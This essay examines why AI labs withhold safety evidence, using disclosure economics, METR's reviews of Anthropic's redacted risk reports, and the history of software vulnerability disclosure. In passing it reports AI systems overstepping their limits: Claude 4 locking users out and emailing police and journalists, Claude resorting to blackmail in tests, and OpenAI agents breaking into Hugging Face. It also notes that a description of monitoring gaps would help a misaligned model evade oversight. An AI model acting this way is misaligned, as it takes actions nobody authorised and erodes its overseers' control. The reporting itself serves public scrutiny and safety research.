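# When secrecy about AI safety work undermines trust in safety claims

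## Safety claims and the evidence labs hold back

Companies that build advanced AI models publish documents stating that the risks from those models are acceptably low, but they keep part of the supporting evidence private. Some of it would help people who want to misuse the models, some would help rival companies, and some would embarrass the company that released it. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust a conclusion when they can see only part of the evidence for it. Most of the precedents for this dispute come from software security, where people long argued over when someone who finds a flaw in a program should make it public.

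Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety claim is a lab's public statement that a model, safeguard or practice keeps some risk acceptably low. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", and the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had an internal model, called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and which it did not plan to release.

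A reader who wanted to check the word "low" would need information of seven kinds.

| Kind of information | What it covers | What a reader would ask about the "low" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and policies | The rules by which a lab decides that a risk is acceptable, and what it promises to do when it is not | What separates "low" from "very low"? |
| Test results | Scores and findings from evaluations of a model | How did each model do, including Model 2? |
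| Test materials | The tasks, transcripts and grading methods behind the results | Could a dangerous model have passed these tests? |
| Safeguard designs | How filters, monitors and access controls work | How much of the models' activity do the monitors cover? |
| Known flaws | Working attacks, monitoring gaps and other weaknesses that the lab knows about | Which of them has the lab not yet fixed? |
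| Alignment methods | Training techniques that aim to give a model the intended goals | Why expect good behaviour outside the tests? |
| Incidents and internal measurements | Things that went wrong, and data on how the lab uses its own models | What happened in the cybersecurity incidents? |

Labs release safety evidence mainly in two kinds of document. A system card, which Google calls a model card, comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic argument about the overall risk from a lab's models, and it often has a private version and a redacted public version, from which specific information has been removed. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially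 to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later report, on a model named Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and by August it had dropped the word "very".

The public can read how a lab describes the safety of its models. A third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims, sometimes sees much more. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has drawn on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company cut from the public text of one report.

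### Credibility, misuse risk and verifiability

Three considerations matter when a lab decides whether to publish or withhold evidence. Credibility is whether outsiders will believe the lab's claim. Misuse risk depends on who could do harm with the information and how much it would help them. Verifiability is whether anyone outside the lab can check the claim, whether that is the whole public or a single evaluator bound to confidentiality.

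Google published no model card when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The assurance may well have been true, but nobody outside Google could check it, and a summary of the tests would probably have given an attacker very little help. Three weeks after the model first became available, Google published a simplified six-page card (Fortune, 2025), although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

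A working jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Anyone who has it can verify it by typing it in, and can misuse it the same way. Publishing a threshold adds almost no misuse risk, but readers still won't know which side of it the model falls on.

Labs can also keep a model's existence secret. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that the public deserves to know how labs contain the risks of models they use only internally, since thieves, rogue employees or the models themselves could cause harm before any release. METR concedes that transparency sometimes weakens security, and that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some protection. As a compromise, it proposes that labs disclose the policies that guide their decisions, without having to share everything about the models.

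### Why labs withhold

Anthropic's notice gives two grounds for redaction: the text would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. People attribute a wider range of motives to labs. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS research programme, sets out most of them. Its author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal, but cautions that they are much less confident about why.

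Avoiding help to attackers is the reason for secrecy with the clearest public benefit. If a lab has found a way past the safeguards of a model that millions of people can already use, a detailed write-up would show attackers how to do it. Secrecy also benefits the lab, but in this case its interests align with the public's.

Keeping test material private also mostly serves the public. Once test questions circulate online, they can enter later models' training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score well without having the ability or good behaviour the test should measure. The researcher Alex Turner named a related risk "self-fulfilling misalignment": a model trained on many texts about AI systems misbehaving may become more likely to misbehave. Turner's essay acknowledges that this risk may not outweigh the benefits of publishing.

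Secrecy meant to avoid helping competitors is harder to judge. A lab that is seen as the only safe one can win corporate customers, and a lab that withholds a good technique will be ahead when regulation tightens. This benefits the lab but harms others, because rivals may release models that the technique would have made safer and outside researchers spend months redoing the work. However, some safety research also makes models more capable. Anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast has a reason to want such work kept quiet, but so does a lab that only wants the capability gain for itself.

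A lab that withholds safety findings to avoid bad publicity is usually serving its own interests. Decision-makers may not want to publish a problem they cannot solve. They may also withhold a solution that works but costs too much to use, since readers would ask why the lab does not use it. A short delay for further work is defensible only when findings are preliminary and readers could easily misread them as an alarm. Fear of legal liability is a similar motive, because a plaintiff or regulator can quote a written account of a known flaw. The people whom the flaw might injure have a strong interest in that account existing.

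Some safety work also goes unpublished because writing it up takes time. A good paper takes weeks, and teams under pressure to ship apply a finding first and describe it later, if at all. A series of small engineering improvements may never strike anyone as material for a paper. Not publishing for these reasons favors neither the public nor the lab. According to the essay, such benign reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work, so a gap in the published record isn't necessarily strategic.

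It is hard for outsiders to tell why a lab withholds evidence, because the motives overlap and the lab picks which one to mention. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]". A reader cannot tell from that line whether the missing pages would help a thief or a competitor.

### What stays unpublished

The most specific account of a publication policy concerns Google DeepMind. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report of 1 April 2025 that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood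 News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the newspaper DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

Many outlets carried the story, but all of the coverage traces back to one newspaper investigation, and the rules are known from insiders, not from a published text. The rules covered "strategic" papers on generative AI in general, not just safety research. They bear on safety because former researchers described particular caution about papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, on safety as well as capability.

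The evidence about OpenAI is personal testimony, and it conflicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI considered "rigorous debate" about the risks crucial. The essay on closed-door research collects several more accounts. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk does get published, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met such pushback on several projects.

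French-Owen and Gao may both be right. French-Owen was describing the large teams that work on practical dangers such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while Gao was talking about a much smaller body of research on catastrophic scenarios. A former policy researcher told the essay's author that it had become much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. That fits the publicity motive better than a concern about attackers.

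The same essay is more favorable to Anthropic, but on weaker evidence. One prominent staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though not everything was published. A lead researcher said more recently that staff are "generally very free to publish things", and that teams weigh the usefulness of a result against the effort of writing it up. Neither is named, and both were describing their own employer.

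*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why self-driving car organisations withhold safety data, and does so more systematically than the evidence above. In 2023, the researchers interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes, for 50 to 90 minutes each. The participants agreed that sharing the records would help everyone, but they still did not want to do it. Several said it was absurd that rival fleets drove the same streets to collect the same data. Privacy, the objection that earlier research discussed most, turned out to be manageable, and the researchers suggest it may serve as an excuse.

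What held the companies back was that the records reveal how a firm thinks. A competitor could infer from them:

- how the firm defines a dangerous event;
- how it builds its machine-learning systems;
- where its cars fail;
- where legal liability might fall.

"The data is the new gold," one participant said, because whoever develops the solutions first gets to market first. Finding the dangerous moments in large amounts of driving data is also expensive. One company had an in-house annotation department of 600 to 700 people, and its managers were unlikely to see the department's work as a public good.

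A lab's archive of failed tests and misbehaving models is much like crash data, since a rival could use it to learn what the lab looks for and where its models fail. But the comparison has limits. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, heard mostly Western views, and may have reached people who were more willing to talk than average. Carmakers also face customers who already demand safety and regulators who can keep an unproven vehicle off the road. Labs have faced less of both pressures, so safety secrets may be worth less to them commercially, at least for now.

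The evidence from 2026 is more about what labs do internally than about research papers. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the reason the company gave was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents. The three said in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that they feared the affair had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts, and no public evidence settles which is right. Whichever is right, the firings may make colleagues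 less frank with outside evaluators.

Other accounts reached the public through the press. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said in November that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast, and that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Such testimony is good evidence that people inside are worried, but readers can't use it to measure the gap.

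### The price of candour

One of the most concrete facts about missing internal safeguards came from a lab itself. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that these filters had not been running on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web covered the disclosure under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lab with the same gap and no risk report would have drawn less press attention.

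In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reported that the model would sometimes lock users out of systems or send mass emails to journalists and the police when it had access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction such as "take initiative". Anthropic also published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Much of the coverage cast the model as a villain. Sympathetic readers complained that the press was punishing the one lab that openly published such findings, while critics answered that Anthropic had seemed to present the reporting of wrongdoers as a feature. The system card does not support the critics' reading, since it describes the behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes". Communications staff at other labs could see that a frank system card had brought Anthropic hostile coverage.

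Some readers trust a lab more when it discloses problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited the company with revealing alarming things it had no duty to reveal, and found the 186-page report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A reader who does not presume this could suspect that Anthropic selected which problems to admit.

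## What outsiders should infer from withheld evidence

A reader who suspects that Anthropic chose which problems to admit has to guess how serious the omitted ones are. Economists have studied this kind of guess since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and listed companies. Their basic answer is to assume the worst, which is harsher than most people's instinct. A milder inference is reasonable when publishing is costly or when outsiders can't be sure there is anything to publish.

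### Why silence counts against a lab

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's paper on warranties and product quality and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* each showed that a seller who can prove how good a product is will find it hard to withhold the proof. Suppose the seller is a lab that has run one safety test, with a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. The lab can publish the score or withhold it, but can't forge it. Publishing costs nothing, outsiders know that the test took place, and the lab wants them to think as well of its model as possible.

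Suppose outsiders at first assume that any silent lab has the average score, 50. Every lab that scored above 50 can then improve outsiders' estimate of it by publishing. Once those labs have published, only labs with scores below 50 are still silent. Their average is 25, and outsiders who notice this lower their estimate to 25. Now a lab that scored 40 also benefits from publishing, so it does. The average among the silent labs drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and keeps falling until it reaches zero. Economists call this unravelling. Even a lab with a poor score ends up publishing it, because otherwise outsiders would assume something worse.

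Real companies do keep quiet about mediocre results. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia offered one explanation, which is that publishing itself harms the company. Let *c* be the size of that harm, measured in the same points, so that a *c* of 10 hurts the lab as much as a ten-point fall in outsiders' opinion. For an AI lab, the harm might be a rival's gain, weeks of lost staff time or the hostile headlines that can follow a frank system card.

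A lab that publishes a score of *x* is left with *x* − *c*. If labs hide every score below some cut-off *t*, outsiders who understand this will credit silence with the average of the hidden scores, which is *t*/2. A lab exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

Labs withhold scores below 2*c*, and outsiders credit a silent lab with a score of *c*. At a cost of 10, labs withhold scores below 20, and at a cost of 30 they withhold everything below 60, including some respectable results. A lab with a 55 then stays silent and gets a credit of 30, because publishing would leave it with only 25. At a cost of 50 or more, no lab publishes, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

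Outsiders seldom know how much harm disclosure would do, though. They usually have to rely on the lab's estimate, which the lab has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the true harm is 10 points but the lab persuades everyone that it is 30. Outsiders then treat silence as a score of 30, and the lab hides every score below 40. The hidden scores average 20, so outsiders overrate them by 10 points on average. Outsiders can also underestimate the harm. If it is really 30 and they believe it is 10, the lab again hides scores below 40, but outsiders treat silence as a score of only 10. An honest lab with a real need for secrecy then gets less trust than it deserves, and it can't easily show why it needs secrecy without revealing the secret.

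### Proof that a test took place

Ronald Dye found another way out of unravelling in 1985. He kept publishing free and let outsiders doubt whether there was a result at all. A lab with nothing to report deserves the average credit of 50, and a lab with a bad score can hide behind it. Let *p* be the probability, in outsiders' eyes, that the lab has a result. Their credit for silence is then a weighted average over the labs with no result and the labs hiding a score below *t*. At the cut-off, that credit must equal *t* itself:

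*t* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)].

The cut-off is *t* = 100√(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that a result exists. If that probability is 50%, scores below about 41 stay hidden. If it is 90%, the cut-off falls to about 24.

| What outsiders know | Scores that stay hidden | Credit for silence | Chance that a silent lab is hiding a result |
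|---|---|---|---|
| A result exists, publishing costs 10 | Below 20 | 10 | 100% |
| A result exists, publishing costs 30 | Below 60 | 30 | 100% |
| 50% odds of a result, publishing free | Below 41 | 41 | 29% |
| 90% odds of a result, publishing free | Below 24 | 24 | 68% |
| 99% odds of a result, publishing free | Below 9 | 9 | 90% |
| 50% odds of a result, publishing costs 10 | Below 52 | 42 | 34% |

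The last row, which combines the two ideas, is probably closest to a lab's situation. The first row has the same publishing cost, but outsiders are certain that the test took place. That certainty alone cuts the credit for silence from 42 to 10, and it leads the lab to publish scores between 20 and 52 that it would otherwise withhold, even though nobody forces it to.

A lab could list the tests it has run, without scores. The list would give an attacker very little, and readers could draw inferences from each result the lab left unpublished. A lab could also register its tests in advance with a hash commitment, a short published code that lets outsiders check later that a hidden document hasn't been changed. In Dye's model, outsiders doubt whether a firm has any evidence to withhold. Google removed that doubt when it said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because Google could easily have published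 a summary of the results, readers had fair grounds to lower their assessment of the model until its model card appeared.

### Do people read silence sceptically?

All of this assumes that outsiders reason about why a lab is quiet. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people reason this way about silence when money is at stake. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or send a blank message, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

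If unravelling worked, senders would show every number from 2 upward, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender showed nothing. A receiver who instead assumes a hidden number is average, and guesses 3, credits a sender who has a 2 with one point too many and a sender who has a 1 with two too many.

Senders showed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld varied with how they said they expected receivers to respond, and Jin and colleagues found those expectations accurate on average. Many receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs, so the error was in what they believed rather than in their arithmetic. This happened when players got no repeated feedback on their guesses. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

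The public probably does worse with labs than the receivers did with senders. The receivers knew that a number existed and what the sender stood to gain. People reading about a new model often don't know which tests the lab ran, and they almost never learn later what it held back, so they don't get the feedback that might teach them scepticism. But many people distrust a large technology company more readily than a stranger with a number on a screen, and the experiment didn't measure that. The finding about senders is safer to apply to labs, whose communications departments have much more practice at judging an audience and deciding what to withhold. Senders who expected to get away with withholding withheld more, and they judged their audience well.

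### Two versions of one risk report

In autumn 2026 the public got some of this missing feedback. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), and it reviewed two sections where the private text gave a different impression from the public one.

The first difference is in how much Anthropic said AI speeds up its own research. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help to build their successors may have less time to notice that a new model is dangerous. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private wording. In private, Anthropic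 put its central estimate just below two and thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, the company considered it plausible that the true overall speed-up was already more than double.

The public sentence accurately gave the company's best guess but left out the doubt. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Someone who reads "not yet" would think the company was some way short of the threshold. With a figure of 1.97 and an admitted chance of being past two already, it is more accurate to describe the company as at the threshold.

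In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic on the main point, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide training metrics,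 but a much weaker reason to leave out a sentence admitting that the factor might exceed two, since a rival learns no technique from that sentence.

The public wording also exposes a gap in the economic models, where outsiders can see that a lab is silent. Readers of Anthropic's February report could at least see the line "[Appendix redacted]". But a sentence still looks complete after its hedge is removed, so even a suspicious reader sees no omission to account for.

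Some outsiders tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from what the company had published. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if a line of code was worth as much as before, a researcher's effective output more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagreed. A researcher's output also differs from the company's overall pace, because ten quickly coded experiments may still have to wait for computing time. In informal polls, staff told METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and most of its team estimated that the pace of capability gains on well-specified tasks had actually risen by a factor of about two.

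In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a reader who looks only at public models can argue that the rate of progress has barely changed, but that this argument fails once unreleased internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) The result surprised Mowshowitz less than other people's surprise at it, since people inside the labs had been loudly warning for some time that progress was speeding up. Outsiders could not see the insiders' evidence, but they could have guessed what it showed from how insiders reacted to it. Yet the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. These are well-informed readers, and many of them seem to have made the receivers' mistake.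 However, insiders' warnings are weak evidence too, since companies that sell AI also gain when people think it is powerful.

The other difference concerns misalignment, where the withheld material consisted of examples. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. The public version argues that risk is low through a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's precautions would probably stop a misaligned model from causing catastrophic harm. Monitoring of the models' behavior inside the company supports the claim about precautions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

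Jurkovic and colleagues still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Unlike a low rating based on good monitoring, which can still hold for a stronger model, one based on limited ability stops holding as that ability grows. A member of the public who read only the redacted version could have accepted the right conclusion for the wrong reason, and then trusted it for too long.

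Anthropic gives the risk of misuse as one of its reasons for redaction, and that reason could well cover these examples. A description of what monitors miss is useful to anyone who wants to avoid them, including a misbehaving model that has read it. Secrecy may have been right in this case, even though the public picture was too favourable.

In both sections, the private text was less reassuring than the public one, as the theory predicts. Two sections of one company's report are a small sample, and not a random one, since commentators would have had little to write about if the two versions had matched. The gap was also modest enough that METR accepted the low rating both times. In the models, outsiders assume that withheld evidence is about average for what might be hidden, which is usually much better than the worst case. A moderate discount of that kind would have served readers of the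 August report better than trusting it fully or assuming disaster.

### Where the models stop fitting

In Verrecchia's model, a lab loses the same amount by publishing any score. Safety evidence is different because the worst findings are often the most dangerous to publish. A lab can describe a trivial flaw in a filter in its system card, but it can't describe a reliable way around the filter, at least until it has fixed the problem. Even a lab that didn't care about its reputation would withhold its most serious flaws to protect people. Outsiders can therefore infer from a lab's silence that the withheld evidence is probably worse than the published evidence, but not that the lab is dishonest.

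The models also assume a single score that everyone interprets the same way. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Even the benchmark data that METR could publish gave an acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Full publication would have made the debate public but would not have settled it.

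A lab with several pieces of evidence can also publish some and withhold others, and a long document looks candid whatever it omits. Small choices in the summary can matter as much as redactions. When METR reviewed the February report's case on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model, by then on sale, had automated research in a key field. The lack of such reports was some evidence, and harder to explain away than the company's own silence, because thousands of customers had the model and most of them had no reason to keep such a feat quiet.

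A result that alarms a regulator may please an investor, so it can be unclear whether withheld evidence is bad news for a company. Anthropic has to consider both audiences, since it had filed to sell shares to the public by late October, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Evidence that AI doubles the pace of research counts against a low risk rating but supports a high share price. A company in that position might hide the figure from regulators while wishing it could show it to investors, so outsiders need to ask whom the company was trying to reassure before they draw conclusions from its silence.

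## How software security settled on delayed disclosure

Customers doubted software companies' reasons for secrecy long before anyone doubted those of AI labs. A vendor (the company or project responsible for a piece of software) might keep quiet about a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. Customers couldn't tell whether the vendor was protecting them from attackers or sparing itself embarrassment. After decades of argument, most of the field came to accept coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the vendor, then publishes it after a patch (a software change that removes the flaw) or when a deadline passes.

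### Locks, ciphers and secrecy

During the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked a well-known lock made by Chubb. He then spent about fifty hours opening a Bramah lock that had been in the maker's window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Some people objected that discussing such weaknesses openly would teach burglars how to break in. In a treatise on locks published two years later, Charles Tomlinson replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", and that honest buyers had the most to gain from knowing.

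In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs turned a similar idea into a rule for military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a short secret that users change from time to time, has to stay hidden. An army can replace a stolen key overnight, but replacing the whole system means re-equipping and retraining everyone who uses it.

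Security engineers call the opposite practice "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) distinguishes between relying on secrecy and using it as one measure among many. Hiding the design of a system that already has the best available defences makes an attacker's work somewhat harder. Making secrecy the main defence is dangerous because the owners then feel safer than they are. One test is whether the system would still be secure if an attacker had read its design. A lab can apply this test to its own filters and monitors to see whether they work only while their designs stay secret.

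Kerckhoffs was writing about designs, though. His principle doesn't settle what to do about a particular flaw in a program that millions of people already run, when publishing it could hurt users who have no patch.

### From private lists to deadlines

In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found flaws could report them to CERT/CC in confidence. Its staff passed the reports to vendors and published an advisory once a patch existed. System administrators also traded details of flaws on mailing lists open only to people the organisers trusted.

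Vendors left many reported flaws unfixed, because they lost little by doing so if nobody outside knew. Attackers found or stole some of the information about these flaws, while an administrator who wasn't on the right list didn't know which program to switch off. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an open mailing list for people who had lost patience with this arrangement. Many of its subscribers practised full disclosure, which means publishing all details of a vulnerability immediately, without waiting for a patch. This gave vendors a strong reason to fix flaws quickly, but attackers could also read the list and sometimes found working attack code there.

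Two policies from 2000 tried to give vendors some time, but not unlimited time, before vulnerabilities were made public. A researcher who used the name Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, which in its second version gave a vendor five working days to answer a first report. If the vendor answered and stayed in touch, the researcher would delay publication. A vendor that ignored the report could expect the researcher to publish the details. In October, CERT/CC, which had been waiting indefinitely, announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available, though it could change the date in unusual cases.

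A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked full disclosure in an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through Microsoft software that year. Culp argued that researchers had given the people who wrote such worms a blueprint by publishing detailed accounts of flaws, sometimes with sample code. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied that before full disclosure, vendors had ignored private reports, and when researchers announced a flaw without details, vendors had dismissed it as theoretical. He believed only full publication had made them act.

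Culp and Schneier were partly arguing about different things. Microsoft had released the relevant patches before Code Red and Nimda struck, and the worms spread because many computer owners hadn't installed them. So Culp was mostly objecting to how much detail people published after a patch, while Schneier worried that without publication there would be no patch. Many disclosure policies now separate the two issues by setting one date for announcing the flaw and a later one for publishing its full technical details.

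Microsoft used to call its preferred approach "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published without the vendor's agreement was irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, and a bitter public quarrel followed. The next month Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The new term dropped that implication, but Microsoft still wanted researchers to wait for the vendor unless attacks had already begun. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, which dates from 2014, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days before disclosure.

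For more than a decade, Google's researchers had also let vendors set the schedule for fixing flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, results that Project Zero (2019) called not "particularly compelling". Google created the Project Zero team in 2014 to hunt for serious unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software. The team gave every vendor 90 days from the report and then published the details, whether or not a patch was ready.

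Project Zero has revised this rule several times, often after complaints. It angered Apple and Microsoft by publishing flaws before they had fixed them. In one case a vendor's regular monthly patch was due two days after the deadline. In February 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, and stopped letting deadlines fall on weekends and public holidays, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days even if the patch came early, which gave a fast vendor's users more time to update. Willis (2020), writing for the team, reported that vendors were by then fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within the deadline. In 2021 it changed to "90+30", which allowed 30 days for installing patches before the technical details appeared, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero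 trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

### NXP against Radboud University

A disclosure deadline means little if a court can ban publication once it passes. In 2008 the chipmaker NXP asked a Dutch court for such a ban.

NXP made the MIFARE Classic, a contactless chip used in the Dutch public transport card, London's Oyster card and many building passes. It kept the chip's cipher, CRYPTO1, secret. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed that they had recovered much of the cipher by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope. By March 2008 a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen had reconstructed all of it and could clone cards. The Radboud group warned the Dutch government and NXP, and planned to publish its paper at a conference in October, seven months later.

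NXP sued to stop the paper. It claimed rights in the secret algorithm and argued that publication would help criminals attack systems whose operators could not replace them in time. On 18 July 2008 the court in Arnhem refused to ban publication, relying on the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judge reasoned that any damage to NXP would come from making and selling a chip with shortcomings, not from an article describing them. The paper appeared in October and explained how to recover a secret key in under a second on ordinary hardware, after one or two attempts to log in to a genuine card reader.

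CRYPTO1 was close to the situation Kerckhoffs had warned about, since operators could not replace a cipher built into millions of cards the way they could change a key. Seven months was too short to replace all the cards and readers, so publication harmed their operators. Silence would also have done harm, because operators were still choosing which chip to buy.

Other courts have blocked publication. In 2013, at Volkswagen's request, the High Court in London temporarily barred Flavio Garcia, who had worked on the MIFARE paper, and two colleagues from publishing an attack on a chip used in car immobilisers. Their paper came out in 2015 with one sentence removed.

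Researchers in the United States also risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline such cases when the accused was doing security research in good faith. Good faith means trying to avoid harm and using the findings mainly to make that kind of system safer, which rules out finding flaws to extort the owners. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, as NXP did, and a state can still bring charges under its own laws.

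### AI and the shorter deadlines of 2025 and 2026

A 90-day deadline makes sense if a vendor needs about that long to write a patch and nobody else is likely to find the flaw before then. Security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that these assumptions no longer hold, according to The Decoder's article *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anand had told a shop about a flaw that let shoppers get expensive goods for free, and the shop replied that ten other people had already reported it over six weeks.

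If other people find a flaw independently at that average rate, about one person every four days, the chance that nobody else finds it within a week is about 19%, and within 30 days it is below 0.1%. Anand picked a striking case, so most flaws surely stay private for longer. But the finders in that case were all honest enough to report the flaw, and nobody knows how many other people found it without reporting it.

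Leaving a patch uninstalled has also become more dangerous. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out which flaw the vendor fixed. Silvanovich (2026), announcing Project Zero's new rules in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that attackers using AI now do this so fast that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume no delay at all. The 30 days that the team used to wait after a patch before disclosing the flaw therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and has no time to negotiate over each one.

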